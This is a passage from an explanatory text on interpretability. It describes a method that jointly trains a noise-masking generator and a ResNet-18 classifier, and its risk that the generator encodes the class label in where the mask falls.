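Building the fragment into the model avoids the need for a substitute. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, from August 2026, trains a mask generator together with a ResNet-18 classifier. The generator looks at the image $x$ and produces a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1, and the classifier receives

$$x_{\text{masked}}=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot N$$

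where $N$ is random noise with the same average and spread as the image's pixel values. The classifier also trains on unmasked images. Other parts of the training objective push the mask to be smooth and mostly close to 0 or 1, and push the classifier to represent the masked and unmasked images alike. The target distribution for the mask's values has an average of about 0.29, so the classifier normally loses most of the image. Its accuracy was still close to that of an ordinary classifier on five tasks.

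For this model, the fragment left after masking is a normal input, and the explanation applies to the model in use. The classifier receives nothing from the rest of the photograph except the average and spread that the noise reproduces. This is an advantage over testing a substitute model, but the approach can't help explain a network that is already trained.

However, the generator receives the whole image and trains together with the classifier, the arrangement that let L2X encode a digit in one pixel. Smoothness and training on unmasked images should make such a code harder to use, but they don't rule it out. The generator could recognise a cat from its ears and then keep a patch of fur whose position encodes "cat" for the classifier. The fragment would be sufficient for the classifier, but it would omit the ears, which had decided the answer.
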